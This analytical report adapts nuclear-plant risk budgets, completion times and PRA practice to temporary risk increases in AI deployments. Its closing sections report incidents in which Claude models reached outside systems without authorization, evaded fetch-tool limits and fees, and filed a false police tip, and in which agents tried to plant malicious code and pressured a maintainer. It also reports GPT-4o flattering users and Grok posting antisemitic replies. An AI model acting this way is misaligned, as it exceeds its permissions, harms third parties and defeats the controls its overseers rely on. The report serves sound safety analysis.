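Suppose the invented plant had 14-day completion times for a generator and for the steam-driven pump. The ICCDPs would be about 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ and 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, or 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ together. If the generator breaks down once every two years and takes four days to repair, and the pump breaks down once every five years and takes two days, the expected added risk is only about 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ per year, a tenth of the sum. The sum is a poor guide to yearly risk because it counts one full 14-day outage of each machine, regardless of how often they break down or how long repairs take.

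Each drive that takes place adds its own risk. If both machines were out of service in the same year, at different times and each for the full 14 days, the added probability of core damage would be 3.5 × 10⁻⁶. The outages are separate events, but either could lead to the same kind of accident.

The NRC recognised this in the same guide, where it told analysts to add up the yearly contributions from different completion times. For each piece of equipment, the calculation is:

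Yearly contribution = outages per year × average length of an outage (in years) × increase in core damage frequency

The sum of these contributions is accurate if the machines have no cut set in common. If they do, analysts must also account for the times when both are out of service. The advice against adding ICCDPs is therefore not a reason to reject a yearly limit, which would need a different input, the number and length of outages.

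### Limits on permanent changes

The NRC limits the yearly effect of permanent changes, including longer completion times, through Regulatory Guide 1.174. The current edition, *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), sorts proposed changes into three regions by how much they raise core damage frequency.

| Region | Increase in core damage frequency (per reactor-year) | How the NRC treats the request |
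|---|---|---|
| III, very small | Below 10⁻⁶ | Considers it without requiring a calculation of the plant's total |
| II, small | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | Considers it only if the operator can reasonably show a total below 10⁻⁴ |
| I | Above 10⁻⁵ | Does not normally consider it |

For large early releases, every figure is a tenth as large. If there are signs that a plant's total risk is well above 10⁻⁴, the NRC wants the operator to concentrate on lowering it, even when the increase is very small.

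Unlike the per-entry limit, this test accounts for how often an outage happens. Suppose the invented plant's owner wants to extend a generator's completion time from three days to six. For planned work, the NRC suggests that analysts could assume an average outage of half the completion time, so the average would rise from 1.5 days to three. If the crew takes the generator out of service five times a year, the change adds 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ per year and falls in Region II. At 1.5 times a year, it adds 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ and falls in Region III. The ICCDP is just under 10⁻⁶ in both cases.

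Analysts can easily underestimate the number of outages if they count only breakdowns. The NRC notes that crews may take a component out for maintenance three to ten times as often as it fails.

The regions apply to one request at a time, so a series of requests could raise the same problem as a series of outages. Starting from an average-maintenance frequency of 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ per year, the invented plant could make seven changes of 10⁻⁵ each and reach 9.5 × 10⁻⁵ without leaving Region II. Only the limit on the total would prevent an eighth. The NRC expects the PRA behind each request to include the effects of earlier changes, and its guide also covers tracking cumulative changes. Otherwise, an operator could present a large change as several very small ones.

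These boundaries are approximate too, but the NRC is stricter about changes that operators approve themselves. If the calculated risk exceeds a guideline, the operator cannot treat the guideline as met but can ask the NRC to review the change.

The NRC could have let risk rise further, until plants provided only "adequate protection", its term for the minimum level of safety a plant must provide regardless of cost. It permitted only small increases because risk estimates are uncertain and new safety issues keep emerging even in a mature industry.

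### The 52-week tally

The closest thing to a risk budget in US practice applies to plants with calculated completion times. Pietrangelo's 2006 draft listed the method's two main additions to the Maintenance Rule process as the flexible completion time and the calculation of cumulative risk. The NRC now has its inspectors check that operators track the risk of all entries beyond the ordinary completion time, and that the cumulative risk over 52 weeks stays within Region II or III. This means the added core damage probability must stay below 10⁻⁵ and the added probability of a large early release below 10⁻⁶. The plant's total core damage frequency must also be below 10⁻⁴ per year.

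One outage that used the whole 10⁻⁵ allowed for a calculated completion time would bring the plant to about the top of Region II and leave almost no room for further increases that year. Without the tally, the invented plant could have the generator and the pump out of service together four times a year, for 7.6 days each time. This would add 4 × 10⁻⁵, which is twice its baseline.

A plant that used its full tally every year would raise its average risk by as much as a permanent change at the top of Region II would. For the invented plant, the average would rise from 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ to 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ per year.

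The tally does not count work that ends within the ordinary completion time, however often it happens. Twenty generator outages of three days each would add 9.9 × 10⁻⁶ to the year's risk but leave the tally at zero. When an outage runs longer than the ordinary completion time, the NRC's template describes the risk to be assessed as the risk from operating beyond that time, which suggests that the first three days of a generator outage still do not count. A seven-day outage would then add 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ to the tally, although its ICDP is 1.15 × 10⁻⁶. Operators cannot use calculated completion times during a refuelling outage, so the tally also omits the risk from those weeks.

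The limit on cumulative risk is also weaker than the limit on a single outage. A plant that exceeds the single-outage limit usually has to shut down. For cumulative risk, the template calls only for a periodic assessment, so the plant could exceed the limit before anyone adds up the figures.

### Targets for time out of service

The Maintenance Rule partly covers the outages that the tally omits. Operators set performance criteria for their equipment, which can include a limit on the share of time it is unavailable. If equipment misses its criteria after a change to the technical specifications, the NRC wants the operator to consider whether that change contributed. The remedy may be to shorten the completion time again or to set a stricter limit in the plant's own procedures.

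A target of this kind limits the number and length of outages together, so it can serve as an indirect yearly limit on risk. If the invented plant allowed a generator and the pump to be out for 2 percent of the year each, about a week, the outages would add 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ per year, assuming they never overlapped. If they overlapped only by chance, the total would be about 9 percent higher. If the crew always serviced the two machines together, the total would be 9.6 × 10⁻⁶, more than five times the figure without overlap, even though each machine would be out of service for the same number of hours.

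Unavailability targets work best alongside a check on combinations of equipment out of service at the same time, which the assessment before maintenance provides. The operator evaluates the problem and takes corrective action after the plant misses a target, so the plant may have run at higher risk for some time by then.

### When a tally should reset

Operators can weaken a limit on a running total by choosing a short period for it to cover. The worst choice would be to reset the total whenever the configuration changes. If the invented plant's generator were out for five days and the pump then failed for the last 12 hours of the job, the two periods would have ICDPs of 8.2 × 10⁻⁷ and 6.6 × 10⁻⁷. Each is below 10⁻⁶, but the total for the job is 1.5 × 10⁻⁶, so staff should be taking extra precautions.

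Resetting the running total of added risk when all the equipment is back in service works for decisions about a single job, because the plant has returned to its baseline. But it doesn't limit the total risk added by repeated jobs, as in the example of the 60 generator outages. A plant could keep two running totals, one for the current job and one for the year.

The yearly total can cover a calendar year or a rolling window of the most recent 52 weeks. Under a calendar-year rule, the invented plant could have the generator and the pump out for 7.6 days at the end of December and another 7.6 days in early January. It would satisfy the limit in both years, even though it added 2 × 10⁻⁵ in little more than two weeks, as much as its baseline risk for a whole year. A rolling window would count the two outages together. The NRC's inspection procedure refers to a 52-week period, which could mean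 either, though a rolling window would serve the purpose better.

### Splitting a job

Suppose the generator needs a 12-day overhaul with an ICDP of about 2 × 10⁻⁶. If the crew divided it into two six-day jobs, each would have an ICDP just under 10⁻⁶ and need only normal work controls. The total added risk would be the same, or slightly higher because the crew would have to reassemble and test the generator twice.

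Splitting the overhaul would not change a rolling total of all added risk, but it would change the tally for calculated completion times. The overhaul would add about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ to that tally if done as one job with an ordinary completion time of three days, but nothing if done as four three-day jobs. All 12 days would still count against the unavailability target.

Splitting maintenance into separate jobs can have a legitimate purpose, because the operator can postpone the second job if a storm approaches or the pump breaks down after the first. If the work is done as one job, the generator may already be in pieces by then, when it is too late to postpone. A sensible rule would let crews divide the work but require the operator to assess all the jobs together when deciding on precautions.

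### Whether unused allowance should carry over

An operator that adds no risk for three years might ask to carry its unused allowance forward and add 4 × 10⁻⁵ in the fourth. The expected number of accidents over the four years would be the same as if the plant had added 10⁻⁵ each year, so carry-over seems harmless on average. The operator also wouldn't have to postpone useful maintenance just because the current year's allowance had run out.

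The objection to letting a plant save unused allowance is that a year with little added risk does not make a later outage any safer. The plant would concentrate its added risk in one year, possibly in one configuration, where an error in the PRA could affect most of the total. The 52-week limit has no provision for saving allowance, which fits the NRC's policy of keeping each increase small.

Once an outage ends without an accident, its risk is over, so a lot of work in January does not make the plant more dangerous in November. A strict yearly budget could still block a low-risk November repair that would make the plant safer. The argument for a yearly limit is that it discourages operators from repeatedly accepting small increases. Reaching the limit could therefore trigger a review of upcoming work instead of an automatic ban.

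If unused allowance doesn't carry over, managers may be tempted to schedule extra work before it expires. A rolling window reduces that temptation because the allowance never expires all at once, and it returns gradually as old outages drop out of the total.

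## How far the risk estimates can be trusted

All of these limits use probabilities that come from a model, the PRA, so they are only as reliable as that model. An operator can count how often a pump fails, but no plant will run long enough to show whether its core damage frequency is really 2 × 10⁻⁵ per year.

### Failure rates, modelling choices and missing accidents

Analysts usually distinguish three sources of uncertainty in a PRA. The first, parameter uncertainty, is uncertainty about numbers such as failure rates. If a plant's generators had failed 10 times in 400 attempts, the best estimate of the chance of failure would be 2.5 percent, but any true value from about 1.2 to 4.6 percent would fit that record reasonably well, and more data would narrow the range.

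Model uncertainty concerns how the plant would behave in an accident. The transcript of the NRC's *Meeting of the Subcommittee on Reliability and Risk Assessment* (2007) includes an example from the South Texas Project, where fans cool the rooms that hold the electrical switchgear. Engineers did not know how fast the rooms would heat up without the fans, how much heat the equipment could withstand, or what staff could do in time. They assumed that the equipment would fail and the plant would lose power even with the grid still working. Rick Grantom of South Texas said that, for this application, uncertainty about failure rates was "pretty much irrelevant".

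Analysts also have to decide what counts as success. At the same meeting, an industry analyst gave the example of a design that calls for 2,000 gallons of emergency feedwater a minute, although a calculation shows that 700 would keep the core covered. If the PRA uses the lower figure, one pump may be enough where the design requires two, so losing one appears much less serious.

Completeness uncertainty comes from accidents missing from the model. Some are left out because they seem too rare to matter, and others because nobody has thought of them. Analysts can test a doubtful failure rate by changing it and rerunning the model, but they cannot do that for an accident nobody has imagined. Protection against such accidents has to come from rules that do not depend on the PRA, such as the 30-day maximum.

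### Estimates and the accident record

The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. Three accidents in that time severely damaged reactor cores: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, where three reactors melted down. The rate is 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year if we count accidents, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ if we count damaged reactors. Including partial melting at small early reactors would raise both figures. The median estimated rate for US reactors is 5 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, between a third and a fifth of the observed rate.

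With so few accidents, part of the gap could be luck. If the true rate were 5 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year everywhere, we would expect one accident in 20,000 reactor-years, and the chance of three or more would be about 8 percent. Excluding Chernobyl, whose Soviet design was very different from that of US reactors, leaves two accidents, and the chance of two or more would be about 26 percent. The record therefore weakly suggests that the estimates are too low. The US record, with its single accident, is even weaker evidence and fits any true rate from about 7 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.5 × 10⁻³.

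Siu and colleagues say such counts ignore later improvements, and those improvements are real. After Three Mile Island, operators changed their training and control rooms, and after Fukushima, US plants bought portable pumps and generators. But the industry always fixes the weakness that caused the last accident, so it can point to improvements after any accident. Those improvements do not show how many unknown weaknesses remain.

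Fukushima is an example of a completeness problem. A tsunami flooded backup power equipment at several reactors at once. A PRA that covered only failures inside a single reactor would have missed this, no matter how good its data was.

### When errors cancel

In its 2011 guide to changing technical specifications, the NRC argues that uncertainty affects risk estimates less for a longer completion time than for, say, a new plant design. It reasons that similar errors affect the estimates before and after the change, and that a longer outage exposes the plant to the same kinds of accident for more time and is unlikely to introduce new ways to fail.

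This works well for accidents in which the out-of-service equipment makes no difference. Suppose the invented plant's PRA leaves out a pipe break that damages the core at a rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵ per year, whether or not the generator is available. The true baseline is then 3 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 2 × 10⁻⁵, and the true frequency with the generator out is 9 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 8 × 10⁻⁵. The increase is still 6 × 10⁻⁵, so the ICDP is correct even though the PRA's baseline is a third too low.

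Subtraction removes an error that adds the same amount to both frequencies, but not one that multiplies both, so it does not work for accidents that the generator helps to prevent. If the whole increase comes from losses of outside power, and these happen twice as often as analysts think, the true increase is 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ per year, and the job reaches an ICDP of 10⁻⁶ in three days instead of six.

The worst omission is an accident that barely affects the baseline risk. Suppose the PRA omits a flood that happens once in 10,000 years, cuts off outside power, and disables both the second generator and the steam-driven pump. Only the first generator, which has a 2.6 percent chance of failing, could then prevent core damage.

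| Source of risk | Frequency with the first generator available (per year) | Frequency with it out (per year) | Increase (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents in the PRA | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Omitted flood | 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 9.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Total | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ |

Omitting the flood makes the baseline only slightly too low, but the true increase is 2.6 times the estimate. The job's added risk would reach 10⁻⁶ after 2.3 days. The flood was always possible, but the outage removed the one machine that made it survivable.

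Cautious assumptions can cause a similar error. Analysts at South Texas assumed that an earthquake strong enough to break one component would break all similar ones. The NRC's reviewers called this assumption conservative, and it is for total risk. But if all the generators fail together in the model, the calculated earthquake risk doesn't rise when one is out for repair, even though that generator might have survived a real earthquake that broke the others. The effect is probably small at South Texas, where strong earthquakes are rare.

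### The advisory committee's review

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of outside experts who advise the NRC, examined calculated completion times before the agency approved them. The NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Reliability and Probabilisic Risk Assessment* (2006) is the transcript of an April 2006 meeting. George Apostolakis, who chaired it, was fairly satisfied with the industry's peer reviews of PRAs, but wanted to know who would review the risk monitors that operators derive from them. NRC staff had no comparable formal process for reviewing the monitors. They planned to visit each plant and follow a few configurations from the PRA through to the monitor, though South Texas had a database of more than 20,000 precalculated configurations.

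The committee also learned that two plants had volunteered to try the method and then withdrawn. Bob Tjader of the NRC said the plants had not felt able to upgrade their PRAs in time. Apostolakis was surprised, because every US plant had been through peer review. Biff Bradley of the Nuclear Energy Institute explained that the new method required a higher standard, which a plant might not meet even after resolving all its reviewers' findings.

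NRC staff spent three and a half days at South Texas in June 2006. They concluded that its PRA, software and training appeared sufficient, but they found several gaps:

- Analysts had dropped some fires from the PRA as unimportant, and needed to check whether those fires mattered when particular equipment was out of service.
- The PRA did not fully cover some functions in the technical specifications, so South Texas removed those items from its request.
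- The plant had not finished its uncertainty analysis, so the reviewers could examine only the plan for it.

When the committee met again in March 2007, it heard from Andrew Howe, the NRC's lead PRA reviewer, who had worked at a nuclear plant. He said the monitors used for the Maintenance Rule could give "a feel" for the risk by relying on averages for conditions that vary over the year. A monitor that sets completion times has to account for the variation or assume the worst case.

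Apostolakis worried that an operator might use the method so often that "this temporary thing is way too permanent". The staff replied that operators would have to review the added risk at least every two years and correct the programme if it exceeded the guideline for permanent changes. Apostolakis objected that the two calculations start from different baselines, zero maintenance for a single outage and average maintenance for a permanent change. Gareth Parry of the NRC thought the results would converge over many years, and the staff agreed to clarify their text. Otto Maynard, a committee member, added that if one long outage replaced two short ones, the tally of added risk would show an increase even if the plant had become safer.

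The staff had also decided that a possible common cause need not shorten the completion time, as long as operators checked the remaining equipment and considered extra precautions.

Another member, Said Abdel-Khalik, asked whether anyone had found an existing fixed time to be too long. Neither the staff nor South Texas knew of a case. According to the NRC's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Subcommittee on Reliability and Probabilistic Risk* (2007), the staff had considered abolishing the fixed times but decided against it for practical reasons. One of these reasons was that an operator who discovered a fault in the risk software while relying on it would need another way to decide what to do. The possibility of such a fault is a strong argument for keeping a simple rule alongside a complicated one.

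*Analysis of EDO Response to ACRS Letter on Risk-Informed Technical Specifications* (Banerjee, 2007) records that in April 2007 the committee agreed that the guideline's requirements were acceptable. At the March meeting, the staff still had concerns about details of the industry's guidance on uncertainty. They also neither endorsed nor rejected the ceiling of 10⁻³ per year on core damage frequency, although it would bind any plant that adopted the guideline.

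### Keeping the model up to date

A PRA can become inaccurate within a few years of the NRC approving its use, as crews modify equipment, managers rewrite emergency procedures, and failure rates change. The NRC found that its oversight lacked a routine inspection to check that a PRA still matched the plant after approval.

To develop one, a working group visited eight sites whose operators had volunteered. It found that the operators were generally keeping their PRAs current enough, but that they relied too much on what individual staff knew and documented too little. Most had a clear process for telling PRA analysts about engineering changes, but the analysts often learned about operations, maintenance and problems at other plants through personal contacts and industry meetings.

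The NRC describes several potential problems from the visits, none of them formal violations:

- One plant had changed the drains so that the rooms for its steam-driven and electric feedwater pumps were connected. Its flood model left out the chance that the valves protecting the electric pumps' room would fail to close.
- Another had installed two extra diesel generators, and its PRA counted either one as enough. In fact the control system required both to be running unless staff overrode it, and the model left out the chance that they would fail to do so.
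- A third had last updated its failure data in 2016. It had put off the next update because its staff were busy introducing calculated completion times and another programme based on the PRA.

The operator with the old data reasoned that updating it would hardly change the plant's core damage frequency. It did not check how the update would affect completion times, and that effect could be much larger, as with the omitted flood.

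Under inspection guidance dating from July 2026, two of the year's maintenance-risk samples at most sites should include a closer look at how the operator keeps its PRA current. Inspectors check whether important modifications and procedure changes reach the analysts, whether a log tracks changes waiting for the next update, and whether outside specialists have reviewed major upgrades. They also give priority to completion times that rely on new PRA methods. Operators should typically update the PRA at least every two refuelling outages, which can mean a gap of three or four years.

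These inspections should catch forgotten valves and old data, but they are less likely to catch an accident that neither the operator nor the inspector has thought of.

### The penalty for a wrong assessment

Under Appendix K of Inspection Manual Chapter 0609, its 2026 manual on maintenance mistakes, the NRC starts with the risk deficit:

Risk deficit = actual ICDP − ICDP that the operator calculated

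If the operator made no assessment, the deficit equals the full actual ICDP. A mistake is usually minor if correcting it would not have put the job in a higher risk category or required more precautions. If an error in the PRA affected decisions about running the plant, the deficit is calculated without first checking whether the error is minor.

The NRC then rates the mistake Green, White, Yellow or Red, from least to most significant. These ratings are separate from the colours on a plant's risk monitor. The rating depends on the deficit and on how many of the four kinds of risk management action the operator carried out effectively, not counting any already included in the risk calculation.

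| Risk deficit | No precautions | One or two kinds | Three or more kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10⁻⁷ | Minor | Minor | Minor |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | Green | Green | Green |
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | White | Green if below 5 × 10⁻⁶, otherwise White | Green |
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | Yellow | White if below 5 × 10⁻⁵, otherwise Yellow | White |
| Above 10⁻⁴ | Red | Yellow if below 5 × 10⁻⁴, otherwise Red | Yellow |

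Suppose planners at the invented plant schedule six days of generator work. They calculate an ICDP of 9.9 × 10⁻⁷, just low enough for normal work controls, but they overlook another crew's plan to take the steam-driven pump out of service for the last two days. The actual ICDP is 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ for the first four days plus 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ for the last two, which totals 3.3 × 10⁻⁶. The risk deficit is 2.3 × 10⁻⁶.

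The mistake is not minor, because a correct assessment would have called for extra precautions. If the crew took none, the finding is White. If they happened to work around the clock and keep other people away from the second generator, those precautions would count as two kinds of action, and the finding would be Green.

The cut-offs in the NRC's flowchart are more lenient than its own rule of dividing the risk by about three. For example, a deficit of 4 × 10⁻⁶ with one kind of precaution is rated Green, even though a third of that is 1.3 × 10⁻⁶, which is still above the usual limit for Green.

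If the actual ICDP is 10⁻⁵ or more, the NRC first subtracts 10⁻⁶ from the deficit, perhaps because that much risk would have needed only normal controls. This subtraction would make an unassessed job with an ICDP of 1.05 × 10⁻⁵ and no precautions White instead of Yellow.

This system penalizes operators for careless assessments even when no accident follows, and gives them a reason to err on the side of caution, because an overestimate produces no deficit. But the "actual" ICDP is also a calculation. The NRC normally expects the operator to redo the assessment, and may have its own analyst do a separate one if it doubts the operator's methods. If the original and corrected calculations both leave out a possible flood, the deficit will not include the risk from it.

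### Whether results have improved

US reactors produced about two thirds of their maximum possible output in 1990, nearly nine tenths in 2000 and slightly more in most years since. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from several per reactor each year in the mid-1980s to fewer than one by the late 1990s. Maintenance while reactors were running became common during the same period, and Weglian attributes part of the improvement to it.

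Higher output is poor evidence of safety, because doing maintenance while a plant is running instead of during refuelling shutdowns raises output even if the plant becomes no safer. A decline in unplanned shutdowns is better evidence, because each one is an initiating event that could lead to an accident. But much of that decline came before operators had to comply with the Maintenance Rule in 1996. Other changes could also explain it, including better training after Three Mile Island, more sharing of information about failures between operators, company mergers, and the closure of some poorly performing reactors. The rule applied to every plant at once, so there is no comparison group of similar plants without it.

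Equipment reliability is a more direct measure. Diesel generators fail somewhat less often in Ma's recent data than in the older data, but more time in maintenance could cancel that gain.

The lack of core damage accidents in the United States since 1979 is weak evidence about the risk of at-power maintenance. US reactors have run for about 2,600 reactor-years since 2000. If the core damage rate were 5 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, the chance of no accident in that time would be 88 percent. At four times that rate, it would still be 59 percent.

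Calculated completion times could provide a better test, because plants adopted them on different dates. Researchers could compare equipment failures and time out of service before and after each plant adopted them, using plants that had not yet adopted them as a control. Zoulis only modelled the possible effects. At the 2007 meeting, Jay Phelps of South Texas said the plant did not often use the longer fixed times it already had, which included 14 days for a diesel generator. This is mildly reassuring, but it is one operator's account from before the plant began calculating its own limits.

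## Which risk increases in AI deployments are temporary

The nuclear method applies to temporary risk increases, such as the one from a pump being out of service for repair. Some changes to AI systems are also temporary, but others are permanent, and a limit on duration is no use for those.

### What a configuration would include

Most of the AI systems in question are large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and then answer questions, write code or, as agents, carry out tasks on a computer. The model is only part of what a company deploys. To describe the state of the whole system at a given time, a developer would have to record at least six things:

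- The model version, since companies revise a model many times under one name.
- The instructions that the developer places ahead of every conversation, usually called the system prompt.
- The tools and permissions, such as web access, email, or a password to a customer's accounts.
- The safeguards in force. Many are classifiers, programs that check conversations and block dangerous ones.
- The users: how many there are, and whether anyone has vetted them.
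- The monitoring, meaning what the developer records and how soon somebody looks at it.

The same model can be much more dangerous in one configuration than in another. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), by Claude's developer, Anthropic, says that AISI had deliberately left internet access on and that the safeguards Anthropic applies to general releases were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations. According to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*, AI agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer into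 approving it. Customers could not buy the model in that configuration, so the nine runs are weak evidence of how often the commercial version would do the same.

The parts also interact, as the generator and the pump do in the invented plant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that combined several changes. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they may have made the model flatter its users. One change added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery.

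### Baseline, duration and restoration

The natural baseline is the configuration that the developer approved for release, with every safeguard on and the monitoring working. This is close to a plant's zero-maintenance baseline, but it changes more often. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. If each update became the new baseline, a long series of small risk increases would go unrecorded, so a developer would also need to keep an older version for comparison.

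Duration should be measured from when a change reaches its first user until the last user is back on the restored configuration, whether or not anyone has noticed a problem. Hours are a less precise measure of risk for AI deployments than for reactors, because a bad chatbot update can do far more harm in an hour with millions of users than in an hour-long trial with a few thousand. A developer might therefore count conversations or completed tasks as well as time.

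Restoration means that the missing part works again and somebody has checked it. For an update, it means going back to the earlier version and confirming that it still works properly with everything else that has changed since.

### Four kinds of change

| Change | Example | What ends the risk increase | Nearest nuclear equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safeguard is missing for a time | A filter for questions about biological weapons is off | Switching it on | A pump out for repair |
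| An update that the developer can roll back | A new version flatters users | Returning to the old version | A faulty new part that the crew can replace |
| A lasting rise in capability or access | A stronger model, or permanent access to customers' email | Nothing, unless the developer withdraws it | Selling the second generator |
| Exposure that outlasts its cause | Outsiders copy the model | Nothing | Radioactive material escaping from the plant |

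Among the risk increases in AI deployments, only those from missing safeguards and reversible updates resemble the temporary increase when a nuclear plant takes a pump out for repair. Whether an increase counts as temporary depends on what the developer can undo, so its classification can change later. An update stops being reversible if the developer deletes the old version, and the added risk from trial access to a tool becomes lasting if nobody ends the trial.

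### Safeguards that were missing for a time

The longest documented gap involved the classifiers that stop Claude from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* summarizes Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards in May 2025, but until April 2026 the classifiers did not run on the platforms where outside contractors talk to its models and rate the answers. About 50,000 people had access, and many of the vendors that hired them could not have screened out even the less capable threat actors that Anthropic worries about.

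A software setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the record of flagged conversations. This was a common-cause failure, since one mistake removed the safeguard and the means of noticing that it was gone.

Anthropic later had a Claude model search every message people had sent in those eleven months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Most came from Anthropic's own teams or from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to misuse a model. Staff read the 62 from neither source, plus 30 of the red-teaming ones, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is reassuring about what happened, but less so about the risk Anthropic took.

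The case also shows that a baseline can be documented without ever having existed in practice. The classifiers had been missing from the contractor platforms since the day Anthropic introduced them elsewhere, so there was no earlier, safer state to return to. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, published while the gap was open, did not consider those platforms and rated the risk very low. Anthropic has since corrected the rating to low. A test on the first day would have found the gap. If a filter instead works at first and then fails silently at a random time, testing every 30 days would find the failure after 15 days on average.

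Testers switch off other safeguards on purpose, such as those meant to keep a model from carrying out cyberattacks, to measure what it could do without them. Nuclear plant crews similarly take a generator out of service to test it. This becomes dangerous when something else fails at the same time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four tests in which the safeguards were off as planned but the test environment was connected to the open internet by mistake. Claude, which had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems.

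One of those four incidents happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until August. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed the set that contained it. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other cases as serious. Each test ended long before anyone knew it had gone wrong, so no deadline for restoring the missing protection could have helped, though checking the connection before the test might have.

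### Updates that developers rolled back

OpenAI began releasing the flattering version of GPT-4o on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The model's replies also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Automated tests and a trial with a small number of users had given good results, although some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. None of OpenAI's checks before release tested for flattery.

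By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong with the update. That night it changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm, and on Monday it started to restore the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. The update lasted about five days from first release to full rollback.

The five-day lapse was much shorter than the eleven-month one, but its exposure may have been larger. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week, ten thousand times the number of contractors with access to the unfiltered Claude models. The ChatGPT lapse risked giving unhealthy advice to a great many people, while the Claude lapse risked helping perhaps one person with a weapon, so neither duration nor the number of users would be enough to rank them.

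xAI's chatbot Grok, which replies to posts on the social network X, went wrong faster. By the company's account in July 2025, it changed some code at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, and the change brought back old instructions. These told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, and to reflect the tone of the posts it was answering. Grok went on to post antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler. xAI noticed bad replies the next morning and switched the replies off that afternoon, about 16 hours after the change. It said that the underlying language model was not at fault. A developer that tracked only model versions would have recorded no change at all.

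Both companies could reverse their updates because they ran the models on their own computers, but a rollback only stops new harm. For example, the rollback on Tuesday did not restore the job of anyone who had quit that weekend on GPT-4o's encouragement. The nuclear measure has the same limit, since it covers the probability of an accident during a repair, while other calculations cover the consequences.

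### Anthropic's suspension of web access

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reported that Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and had submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Claude had also got around token or fee requirements on data, and had used link-shortening services to evade limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

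Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. It was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages at the time. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. Anthropic told the police about it on October 7, 81 days later.

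Anthropic responded by cutting web access in all its internal tests, according to *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026). A Ukrainian report, *Anthropic Cannot Reliably Control Its AI Agents* (Syzov, 2026), adds that access would stay off until the company was confident it could control its agents, and that Anthropic found the problems during a review that began in July.

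Switching off the web access would not fully reverse this change, because Anthropic attributes most of the incidents to what it calls persistence, Claude's habit of working around a restriction instead of stopping. That habit will remain in the model until retraining removes it, and Anthropic says it is changing its training for this purpose. Meanwhile, the suspension covers internal evaluations, so it does not address any similar habit in models that customers use with web access.

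Restoration usually lowers risk, but when Anthropic restores web access, the risk will rise again unless the retraining has worked. The suspension is more like keeping a reactor shut down until engineers understand a fault, and it has no fixed end date.

### How long each case lasted

| Case | Start | When the developer noticed | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | April 24, 2025 | By April 27 | Rollback, complete around April 29 |
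| Grok's old instructions | July 7, 2025, late evening | Morning of July 8 | xAI switched off replies that afternoon |
| Missing biological classifiers | May 2025 | By April 2026 | Classifiers running from April 2026 |
| Intrusion by an early Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August 2026 | The test had already finished |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | July 18, 2026 | Between July and October 7 | Suspension of web access, announced October 9 |

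Developers usually took longer to notice a problem than to fix it. Anthropic had another such incident in spring 2026, when a few contractors exploited a flaw to get an API key, a password that lets software use a model directly. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the classifiers that block biological misuse. After an outside tip in April, Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes. A repair deadline that started when Anthropic learned of the problem would have covered at most the last 90 minutes of those several weeks.

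Nuclear plants have hidden faults too, but their operators plan most maintenance and can calculate the risk beforehand. In the AI cases here, apart from AISI's deliberate test, the developers chose to release an update or run a test but did not know that the change had also removed a protection or altered the model's behaviour.

### Exposure that nobody can recall

The contractors with the stolen key did not take the model's weights, the numbers learned in training and needed to run a copy. If they had, cancelling the key would have ended their access to Anthropic's computers, but they could have kept using the model elsewhere and removed its safeguards.

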